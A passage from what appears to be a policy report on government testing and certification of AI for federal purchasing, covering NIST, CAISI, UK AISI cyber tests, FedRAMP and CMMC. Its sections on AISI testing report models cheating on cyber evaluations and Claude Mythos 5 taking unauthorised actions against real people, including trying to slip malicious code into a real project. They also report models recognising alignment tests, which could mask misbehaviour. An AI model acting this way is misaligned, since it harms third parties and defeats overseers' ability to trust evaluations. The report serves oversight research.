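NIST can score millions of comparisons automatically because two photos either show the same person or they don't. The error rates it reports follow an international standard that developers and buyers already accept. The test also closely resembles the software's actual job of comparing photographs. As long as the test photographs stay hidden, developers can improve their rank mainly by making fewer mistakes.

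A general-purpose language model is used for many different tasks. A summary of a benefit claim may be accurate but leave out the most important fact, and two competent graders may disagree about how much that matters. The AI graders in Anthropic's test of political even-handedness also disagreed sometimes. An average score over many tasks would hide how well the model does the one an agency cares about, and the score could change with the system prompt.

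NIST also has a harder time getting access to large language models than to face recognition software. A face recognition developer can send NIST a compact piece of software, but the developers of the largest language models usually keep them on their own servers and guard the weights closely. CAISI, the part of NIST that tests these models, has to negotiate access with each company.

### NIST's July 2026 initiative

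In July 2026 NIST began applying the same method to other kinds of AI. Its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) tests models on hidden data, with NIST as a neutral third party, and publishes scores by model name with margins of uncertainty. Participation is voluntary.

The main change is that outside organisations can also supply tests. Under the plan published by NIST (2026), an organisation can provide a private dataset and a task to perform on it. NIST runs the submitted models on that task, and the organisation learns how well they handle its data. Developers see how their models compare with others without seeing the test. NIST's *FAQs* say that it will protect both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

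AITE started with three tests and results from one model. In the tests, models that work with both images and text analyse pictures from quantum science, genomics and public safety video. NIST plans four phases of growth and hopes to eventually have hundreds of tests. It has set no dates and says the pace will depend on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. In the early phases, it will choose datasets partly for how easy they are to add.

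For now, the results are of little use to most federal buyers. NIST warns that a model's score on one of these tests may not carry over to new data or tasks, so an agency can learn almost nothing from a high score on images of quantum dots about how well a model will read benefit claims. The agency could offer NIST a set of its own claims, with the correct answers, as a new test. If NIST accepted it, the agency could require bidders to enter their models and compare them on claims that no vendor had seen.

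## Government testing of frontier models before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of NIST, is the federal government's main contact for companies that want their AI tested. It examines frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, often before their public release. Developers take part voluntarily. CAISI mostly looks for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. The tests could still affect ordinary government purchases, because the government could refuse to buy from developers who decline testing.

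### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the centre in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In April 2024 the institute agreed to test models jointly with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). That August it reached research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The two institutes then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and AISI published the results in November and December 2024.

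The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI in 2025 and moved its focus from safety towards standards and cooperation with industry. The US Department of Commerce also told it to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents about its work still use the name CAISI.

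On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the announcement a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

The announcement disappeared within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that on 11 May the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why. The page had described the government's access to the models in some detail. Deleting it did not in itself cancel any agreement.

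### Access to unreleased models

NIST wrote in the deleted announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers frequently give CAISI models with "reduced or removed safeguards". Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a model correctly answers 120 of 200 questions about attacking networks (60%) without safeguards, but its public version answers only 10 (5%) and refuses the rest. The 5% score shows what someone would get by simply asking, while the 60% score shows what they might get by bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model.

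Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a national security group that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and after release. NIST did not specify how long testers keep a model or whether they can inspect its internal workings. It described the outcome as shared information and "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that a developer who disagrees with a finding can release the model anyway.

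By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements also cover assessments after release, so the total is not limited to pre-release tests. If all 40 followed the first agreements of August 2024, CAISI completed an average of about two a month.

### What CAISI publishes

NIST did not name the unreleased models or report how they performed, although it publishes the error rates of face recognition algorithms under their developers' names. CAISI's published assessments include several Chinese models that anyone can download, which it can test without the developer's permission. In 2026 it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the British institute, and they found the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

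CAISI has also helped create a test for others to use. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed under a research agreement with the centre. The government chose the subject. Experts compiled 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions have both harmless and harmful uses, while earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests.

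Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally right about 50% of the time, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark has 600 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about four percentage points. It can therefore distinguish the best models from the average, but not two models a couple of points apart.

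More worryingly, models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

DualChem shows why a dangerous-capability score makes a poor pass mark. A model that answers more chemistry questions correctly is more useful to both legitimate chemists and poisoners. Accuracy also doesn't directly measure "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know. If novices could answer 40% of the questions with a search engine, a model that scores 67% adds much less than it would if they could answer only 5%. In late 2026, NIST was taking comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift.

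Scale keeps the questions private. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government must interpret the results and make the decisions, but added that Scale could build similar tests "over and over again" in other fields. Scale sells testing services, so it has a commercial interest in the government wanting more tests.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump nearly signed a stricter order on pre-release testing but withdrew it on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back in competition with China. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), that draft would have asked developers to share models for up to 90 days before release.

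The order he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cut this to 30 days. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process would measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers could use the framework to ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it and help choose "trusted partners" to use it early.

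The order defines a covered model only by that threshold, which developers cannot look up. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order gives CAISI no named role, although the Commerce Secretary advises on the process through NIST's director.

| | CAISI's agreements | Framework under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA's director designates models |
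| Main subjects | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| When the government gets access | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Secrecy | CAISI leads unclassified tests; classified testing is also possible | Classified benchmarks |
| Developer's participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The 30 days come before release to the partners, not to the public. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 October, government testers could have it from 1 September, and the public might not get it until much later. The partners are meant to use the time before public release to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

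Trump also specified that this part of the order does not let the government make developers obtain a licence, a permit or "preclearance" before they build or release new models.

The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA's director would both set the standard and decide which models met it, with nobody outside to catch errors. In the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposed adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. They would be less independent of the government, because they depend on sponsors such as the Pentagon and several already work for the agencies whose judgment they would be checking.

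### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline" but would not describe it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August, officials went through it with several large technology companies. According to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), officials did not plan to publish the framework and would share the details only with companies that might take part.

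Even those companies had limited access. They had proposed changes to a draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version at the meeting, so they had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026).

Most of what is known comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' August *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" but does not clearly define state of the art. It excludes open models and has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by models they have not yet released. The lack of a reporting process drew attention after a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

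The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that companies not briefed on the framework would stay out because they knew too little about it. Officials had told companies that the administration would hold a public event in August to promote the framework.

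The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month the White House announced its agreement on external auditors. Without a public threshold, list of covered models or set of results, customers can't tell whether a newly released model went through the government's review unless the developer or an official says so.

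If the government published its cyber tests, attackers would learn which abilities it worries about and developers could train for the tests. But it could keep the questions secret while publishing the procedure, the kinds of organisation that qualify as trusted partners and what happens after a bad result. NIST takes a similar approach with face recognition.

### Whether testing can become a condition of sale

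Arnold & Porter advised developers to watch for incentives that agencies might attach to the framework. The firm noted that the order mentions no consequences for staying out, and that voluntary standards may later become requirements in government purchasing. In May, Nick Patience, an analyst quoted by CIO Dive, called CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI a form of "political insurance" for companies that buy AI.

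The order's text does not settle whether agencies can limit a solicitation to tested models. A rule barring developers from releasing a model before a government test would be the kind of preclearance that Trump ruled out. Such a limit is different, because a developer who declines testing can still release the model and sell it to other buyers. The restriction on preclearance also applies only to what this part of the order authorises. Agencies get their power to set contract terms from purchasing law, so the order does not give them the power to require testing or clearly remove it.

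A company that loses a sale could argue that such a condition amounts to a licence in practice, especially if most agencies adopted it. But the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so the company would have to rely on purchasing law. The preference for commercial terms and the push to remove non-essential rules from the FAR would help its case there.

Participants could also gain without any formal condition. Trump told CISA to help agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A developer whose model the NSA has designated might therefore find new customers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

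Testing could affect federal purchasing more directly through the General Services Administration (GSA). CAISI has agreed with GSA to support evaluation at the purchasing stage for USAi, the platform where agencies try models before buying. GSA could use the results to choose which models to offer, or require a CAISI evaluation before adding one.

Taking part in testing does not guarantee a company favorable treatment from the government. Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI, but in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a security risk after a dispute over its limits on military uses of its models. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September.

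The wording of a condition would determine whether it worked. A solicitation could require vendors to give CAISI access to their models, which they can do whatever the result. It could not sensibly require them to stay below a classified threshold, since bidders would not know what the threshold was. If it required review under the August framework, it would exclude every open model, even one that was cheaper and better for the job. At about two evaluations a month, CAISI could probably test the leading models once, but not every update to them.

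### Proposals for mandatory review

Some members of Congress want to require testing rather than just encourage it. In September 2025 senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under their bill, developers of the most advanced systems would have to join an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

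Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian-led federal framework. She told Nolan that oversight belongs where it "can be seen and questioned" rather than inside the national security apparatus.

The main argument for a mandate is that voluntary testing is least reliable for the most dangerous models. A developer who suspects that a model is dangerous has the most to lose from a test, and can decline one or withdraw from the agreement. The people who would suffer from an AI-assisted attack on a hospital or bank have no say in that decision. A mandate would also treat companies alike, whereas the August framework favors those that officials chose to brief.

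Opponents worry about delay and about giving officials control over which products reach the market. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks secrecy has already created that problem. He told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Both Thierer, who wants less regulation, and Trahan, who wants more oversight, object to rules that outsiders can't read.

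In 2026 AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open models had about the same cyber ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Delaying a release by 30 days for testing would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead, and the 90 days in Trump's first draft would have used up between three-sevenths and three-quarters. The added delay would be shorter if government testers worked alongside the developer's own, and it would not reduce the lead in what American companies and agencies can use internally.

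A mandate on American developers would also miss foreign models. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. CAISI can test those once they are public, but by then nobody can recall the copies. This limit is a weak reason not to test American models, which attackers could also misuse.

### A British test of hacking ability

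The value of any such review depends on what testers can learn in the time they have. AISI publishes more detail about its tests than the American agencies usually do, and two of its December 2026 reports illustrate the possibilities and problems of such testing.

Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, imitated a small company with weak defences. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test in which three OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had to find and exploit a way in without human help.

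| Simulated network | Model | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 |

In April, no other model had finished even the easier network. The runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 of the network's 32 steps. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the harder network in about five hours, at a median cost of $168. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

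An outside test like this can also check a developer's own judgment. OpenAI had given both Astra models its "Critical" rating for cyber risk, and AISI concluded that the results supported that rating.

But a setup error had given the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The network also had no defenders to watch for intruders and respond to them. AISI warned in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on, as in public use.

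The error makes the result less certain, but the result still has some value because both models had to find a route that nobody had planted. The 12 successes don't establish how often GPT-6.2 Astra would have won from the intended starting point. Even without the error, 12 wins in 12 runs would be weaker evidence of near-certain success than it looks, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would win all 12 about 5% of the time.

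Buyers need a score to come with its test conditions. AISI has also found that a model's measured ability changes when it is allowed to use more computing, and that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. If a contract required a vendor to report "the result of a government cyber test", the same model could get very different scores depending on the computing limit and how carefully someone checked for cheating.

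Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026 AISI discovered that models it was testing had acted against real people outside the test. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with safeguards disabled and internet access deliberately left on. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. It no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests and has strengthened its monitoring.

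A government laboratory that asks for models with their safeguards removed takes on part of the developer's duty to contain them. An agency that hired a private tester would need to specify in the contract who is liable if a model gets out of the test environment and damages a third party's systems.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

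A model might think "this could be a test" and still do exactly what it would have done anyway. It might also have the same thought during ordinary work, in which case its behaviour in tests could be a fair guide to its behaviour in use. The 96% figure alone isn't enough to tell whether either is true.

A hypothetical example shows why a model's ability to suspect a test still worries testers. Suppose they run 1,000 scenarios and the model suspects a test in 960 of them. It always behaves well when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. The testers would see about two failures in 1,000, or 0.2%, but the rate among users who don't make the model suspicious would be 25 times as high. The testers could look separately at the 40 runs in which the model suspected nothing, but that sample is too small. A model that misbehaved 7% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance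 of getting through all 40 without a failure.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models behave differently when they suspect a test. Investigators examined the model's internal activity in test transcripts, and an AI judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped a choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high enough to indicate such a connection, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cheema (2026) objected that the company had not estimated how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A model that is more careful when it suspects a test makes the results too reassuring, while one that plays along with an obviously artificial scenario could make them too alarming.

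One remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this becomes harder as models get better at detecting small differences between tests and real use. Another is to examine the model's internal workings. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, argued that outside evaluators need "white-box" access, which covers these workings as well as the model's answers. Testers can then look for internal signals that the model is treating a situation as a test, even if its output doesn't say so, or suppress those signals and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from such access, but Anthropic's own use of internal evidence supports the argument.

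Few federal buyers could get that access through their contracts. GSA's clause gives the government a right to test a deployed model's answers, and OMB's memorandum on language models tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to hand over model weights. An agency worried that a model behaves differently when it is being tested would have to negotiate for more access or rely on a laboratory that already has it from the developer.

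## Accredited private assessors in cloud and defence contracting

Private firms already assess federal vendors for information security. A company that wants FedRAMP approval for a cloud service hires an accredited assessor to check how it protects data. The Pentagon planned to require similar assessments of many of its contractors starting in November 2026, but suspended the plan in July.

The assessors examine security controls, such as limiting who can log in, recording what users do and fixing known software flaws. They do not test whether an AI model's answers are accurate or fair.

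### How FedRAMP certifies a cloud service

FedRAMP dates from 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in late 2022, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). A cloud provider assembles evidence about its service and hires an assessor to check it. FedRAMP then decides whether to certify the service, but each agency that wants to use it must still issue its own "authorization to operate". FedRAMP used to call its own decision an authorization too, but switched to "certification" to avoid confusion, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Services now fall into classes B, C and D, formerly Low, Moderate and High, and a new class A is for providers working towards one of those.

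FedRAMP accepts work only from assessors it recognises. The rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in June require accreditation by A2LA, a nonprofit that has traditionally judged these firms against ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. An assessor that loses its recognition twice can never regain it. According to the consultancy Elevate's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026*, assessors must also complete two assessments every two years, a requirement that removes inactive firms.

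Assessors have to check every applicable rule. FedRAMP tells them to use configuration data, event records and test results where these can show whether a rule is met. It also tells them to interview the provider's engineers about how the service might fail, then test what the engineers say. FedRAMP (2026) holds the provider responsible for the accuracy of the whole package, including any information an assessor supplied.

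By November 2026 FedRAMP listed 557 certified services. The programme decided that year not to publish prices on its Marketplace, the public list of services and assessors, so a provider has to collect quotes to learn what an assessment costs. A provider that fails has paid for the preparation and the assessment without getting a certification.

### Automated evidence and priority for AI

FedRAMP was slow for most of its history. Before its redesign, nearly 90 services were waiting for authorization, the programme planned to complete only 50 authorizations in the 2025 fiscal year, and new providers expected the process to take two to three years (FedRAMP, 2025). Many new providers also struggled to find an agency to sponsor them.

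In spring 2025 FedRAMP launched 20x, a new authorization route that relies more on automated checks. By August, GSA estimated that an authorization took about five weeks, compared with more than a year in 2024. FedRAMP finished that fiscal year with 144 authorizations and no backlog. The first 20x pilot produced only 12 initial approvals from 26 submissions, so most of the increase must have come from faster handling of applications under the older route, Rev5.

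Automated evidence can reveal faults that sampling misses. Suppose a service runs on 1,000 servers, and 20 of them have a dangerous setting. An assessor who inspects 25 servers at random has about a 60% chance of missing all 20. A script that reads the setting on every server would find them all, and could run again the next day. But the script finds only the faults that someone wrote it to look for, and it relies on data from the provider's own systems. FedRAMP therefore still expects assessors to use technical judgment.

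The 2026 rules apply the same idea to documents. Providers must use automation to update their certification packages as the service changes, according to FedScoop. This suits AI services, which change often. However, even an up-to-date package describes the service's security and contains little information about how a new model behaves.

In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP would prioritise conversational AI services meant for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a service had to be in demand within the government, appear on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule and be able to meet the pilot's requirements within two months. The second pilot, which ran from November 2025 to March 2026, was open only to prioritised AI services, companies that had passed the first pilot, and some security and compliance tools. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions and approved the first services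 on 6 March.

Only 37 of the 557 certified services had come through the new route by November 2026. FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certification in class C that month. A pilot for class D, the most secure, was due by the end of March 2027. FedRAMP says it will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027 and that existing ones will remain active until at least the end of 2028.

Since November, Marketplace pages have also listed the outside services that a product depends on and shown which are certified. An agency choosing an AI writing assistant can therefore check whether a certified product sends text to another company's uncertified service.

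### Certification for defence contractors

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers contractors' own computer systems. The Pentagon created it after finding that contractors were misreporting how well they followed its security rules, according to The Cyber AB's *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026). The Cyber AB, a nonprofit, accredits CMMC's assessors, so it has an interest in the programme's survival.

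CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, a company that holds only basic contract information checks itself every year against 15 requirements. Level 2, for companies that handle controlled unclassified information, has 110 requirements drawn from a NIST standard. Depending on the contract, the company assesses itself or hires a private firm to do it. The Pentagon's own assessment centre carries out Level 3 assessments.

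A private Level 2 assessment needs at least three certified assessors, who work through 320 objectives. The Cyber AB accredits their firms under ISO/IEC 17020, and the Pentagon's centre separately checks each firm's own security. The firm uploads its results to a Pentagon system and issues the certificate itself, whereas FedRAMP makes the final decision on cloud services.

A certificate lasts three years, and the contractor must affirm every year that it still complies. Contractors with limited gaps can get a conditional status and have 180 days to close them. A company without the level named in a solicitation cannot win the contract. A contractor that significantly changes a certified system has to pay for a complete new assessment, which The Cyber AB says discourages contractors from improving their security.

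### The suspension of private assessments

The Pentagon began the first phase on 10 November 2025, mainly with self-assessments. A year later, new solicitations were to start requiring private assessments more widely. On 13 July 2026, in Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), it suspended that second phase and everything after it, blaming "prohibitive compliance costs" and the loss of innovative suppliers. (The Defense Department now also calls itself the Department of War.)

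The suspension also withdrew existing requirements for private assessments. Under the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, programme managers may ask only for self-assessments, and must remove requirements for private assessments from open solicitations, and from existing contracts before the next option period or at the next routine modification. Contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements, and the government still carries out some assessments itself.

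CMMC was still in its first phase when the planned date of 10 November 2026 passed. A task force had asked for comments in the summer and received more than 1,100 responses. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that, according to the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, more than half favoured the pause. The respondents volunteered, and many were contractors who would have had to pay for assessments, so this is weak evidence about whether the assessments are worthwhile. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

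In December a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon, arguing that it bypassed public rulemaking when it suspended CMMC audit requirements (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*). The case matters for the durability of testing rules because CMMC had gone through years of formal rulemaking, and the Pentagon stopped its central requirement with a memorandum.

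Contractors can still volunteer for private assessment, and larger companies can still demand it from their suppliers. In April 2026 L3Harris Missile Solutions asked some suppliers for proof of certification by 30 July, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026) by Secureframe, which sells compliance software. The suspension memo contains no instruction for such companies to drop their own requirements.

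Civilian procurement may also do without outside assessors. In June the FAR Council proposed extending protections for controlled unclassified information to nearly every federal contractor. Secureframe reports that companies would attest to their own compliance, with no private or government-led assessment.

### Cost and capacity

The Small Business Administration estimates that CMMC can cost a small company about $593,800 with a private assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Self-assessment therefore still costs about two-thirds as much. PreVeil, a security software company, puts the assessor's fee at only $30,000 to $50,000 for a small or medium-sized business. The Cyber AB argues that most of the expense comes from meeting the security requirements, which the suspension left in place.

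Sources agree less about whether there are enough assessors. The Cyber AB counted more than 110 firms and about 2,000 certified contractors in August 2026. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) wanted thousands of assessors to shorten waits and lower fees. *The November 2026 Deadline Is Real* (Pacific CMMC Intelligence, 2026), a May newsletter, reported waits of more than six months.

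ISI, a company that helps contractors comply, gives a different explanation in *CMMC Bottleneck*. In February 2026, assessors had capacity for 1,496 certifications but completed 125. ISI says too few contractors were ready, so assessors spent their time on advice and practice assessments instead.

Both views could be right at different times. PreVeil estimates that the defence industry has about 80,000 companies. If half of them needed a new certificate every three years, assessors would have to complete about 1,100 a month, which is within ISI's estimate of capacity. If all of them did, assessors would have to complete about 2,200. A shortage would therefore depend on how many contracts required a private assessment and whether companies prepared steadily or waited for a deadline.

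### When the vendor pays its assessor

Under both FedRAMP and CMMC, the vendor chooses and pays its assessor. Vendors have little reason to choose the firm most likely to find problems, so a strict assessor risks losing customers to a more lenient one. The Cyber AB presents the open market as an efficient alternative to bureaucracy because contractors can hire an assessor without government approval, but this also lets them shop around for a lenient one.

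Accreditation limits leniency because a firm that is too lenient puts its whole business at risk. The Cyber AB also acknowledges that not all candidates passed the security assessment by the Pentagon's centre. That assessment shows that a firm can protect its own systems, but a firm that passes could still be too lenient with a client.

Assessors can also earn income from consulting, which both CMMC and FedRAMP have rules on. CMMC limits what assessors may include in practice assessments, to protect their impartiality, according to Elevate's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors*. FedRAMP is more relaxed and lets assessors offer advice that improves security, provided they keep "enough distance to challenge the provider's claims". This is sensible if an assessor merely points out that a record is unclear, but riskier if the assessor helped design the control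 it is judging.

FedRAMP itself decides on each service, which gives the government a chance to catch a weak assessment. CMMC relies more on the assessment team, whose members must pass a government background investigation. To cut costs, The Cyber AB wants to reduce the minimum team from three assessors to two and replace those investigations with commercial ones. It points out that FedRAMP does not require the government investigation for its lower two levels.

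There is good reason to doubt that companies can assess themselves as reliably as outside assessors can. If they could, these safeguards would be worth little. The Cyber AB says that its own self-assessment was less rigorous than the practice and government assessments that followed. It attributes this to security staff hesitating to report problems that managers might blame on them. In August 2026, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that defence contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high.

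There is less evidence on private assessors. A report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, highlighted CMMC's dependence on private firms to meet demand, according to Secureframe. It is harder to tell how often those firms pass a company that should fail. The Pentagon could estimate this by reassessing a random sample of certified contractors. If its own centre examined 100 and found five that should not have passed, the true rate would probably lie between 2% and 11%. Publishing the results for each assessor would also give firms a reason to be strict, but with more than 110 firms, this would require far more than 100 reassessments.

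### Liability for false claims

A company is liable under the False Claims Act only if it knowingly made a false claim for payment, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A contractor's annual affirmation of CMMC compliance can therefore be evidence against it. A liable company can owe three times the government's losses.

In June 2026 LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had claimed payment on two Navy contracts without meeting their security requirements. The Pentagon's centre had scored the company −170 on a scale from −203 to 110. The alleged failures lasted from May 2021 to March 2025, despite the threat of liability.

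The settlement was also smaller than the Small Business Administration's estimate of what a private certification can cost a small company. LOGZONE's costs may have been quite different, and it faced legal bills and damage to its reputation. Still, a company that thinks it is unlikely to be caught might decide that taking the risk costs less than complying. Settlements over cybersecurity claims came to $52 million in the last fiscal year, according to Pacific CMMC Intelligence. That total covers the cases the government pursued, and it could rise because enforcement improved or contractors behaved worse.

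The suspension leaves this liability in place. The law firm Jenner & Block warned in *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* that contractors should not mistake the suspension for a reprieve. The Cyber AB markets its certificates as "the best insurance policy against False Claims Act risk". A certificate would help a company show it acted in good faith when it was assessed, but wouldn't excuse a false affirmation two years later.

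The Act can also apply to false statements about AI testing if they matter to the government's decision to pay. Here is how it might apply to statements about the fraud detector from earlier sections, assuming the vendor knew the facts.

| Vendor's statement | What happened | Is it false? |
|---|---|---|
| "95% of flags were correct in our tests" | True on a test set that was half fraudulent | No |
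| "95% of flags were correct on the agency's claims" | The vendor never tested on those claims | Yes |
| "An independent laboratory tested the product" | The vendor's own staff tested it | Yes |
| "We tested the product rigorously" | The vendor ran a short trial | Hard to prove |

LOGZONE's case was easier to judge than the last of these because its contracts referred to a detailed standard and government assessors could score the company against it. A prosecutor has much less to hold an AI vendor to when the vendor promises only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, as under GSA's clause. The statement in the first row would mislead the agency but still be legally safe.

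### What a certificate says about an AI product

In autumn 2026 FedRAMP's new listings included the coding tools Cursor and Replit and the AI search service Perplexity. Their certifications show that the services met FedRAMP's rules for protecting data at a given class, but don't cover how often Perplexity gives a wrong answer or whether Cursor writes reliable code. FedRAMP tells assessors not to enforce "ghost rules" that appear nowhere in its requirements, so an assessor who noticed such errors couldn't fail a product for them without a written rule.

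A CMMC certificate provides even less information about an AI product. It applies to particular systems, not to a whole company, as Elevate's *Cyber AB Town Hall 2026* explains. A contractor could hold one for the network where it stores sensitive drawings while selling the Pentagon an AI tool that runs elsewhere. The two schemes overlap when a contractor puts controlled information into a cloud-based AI service, because the contractor must then confirm that the service holds a suitable FedRAMP status or provides equivalent security.

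Security assessments are still useful to agencies buying AI, because even an accurate model can leak benefit records. But the fraud detector could pass every security check and still wrongly flag the same 4,950 honest people.

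## The 2026 White House accord and its external auditors

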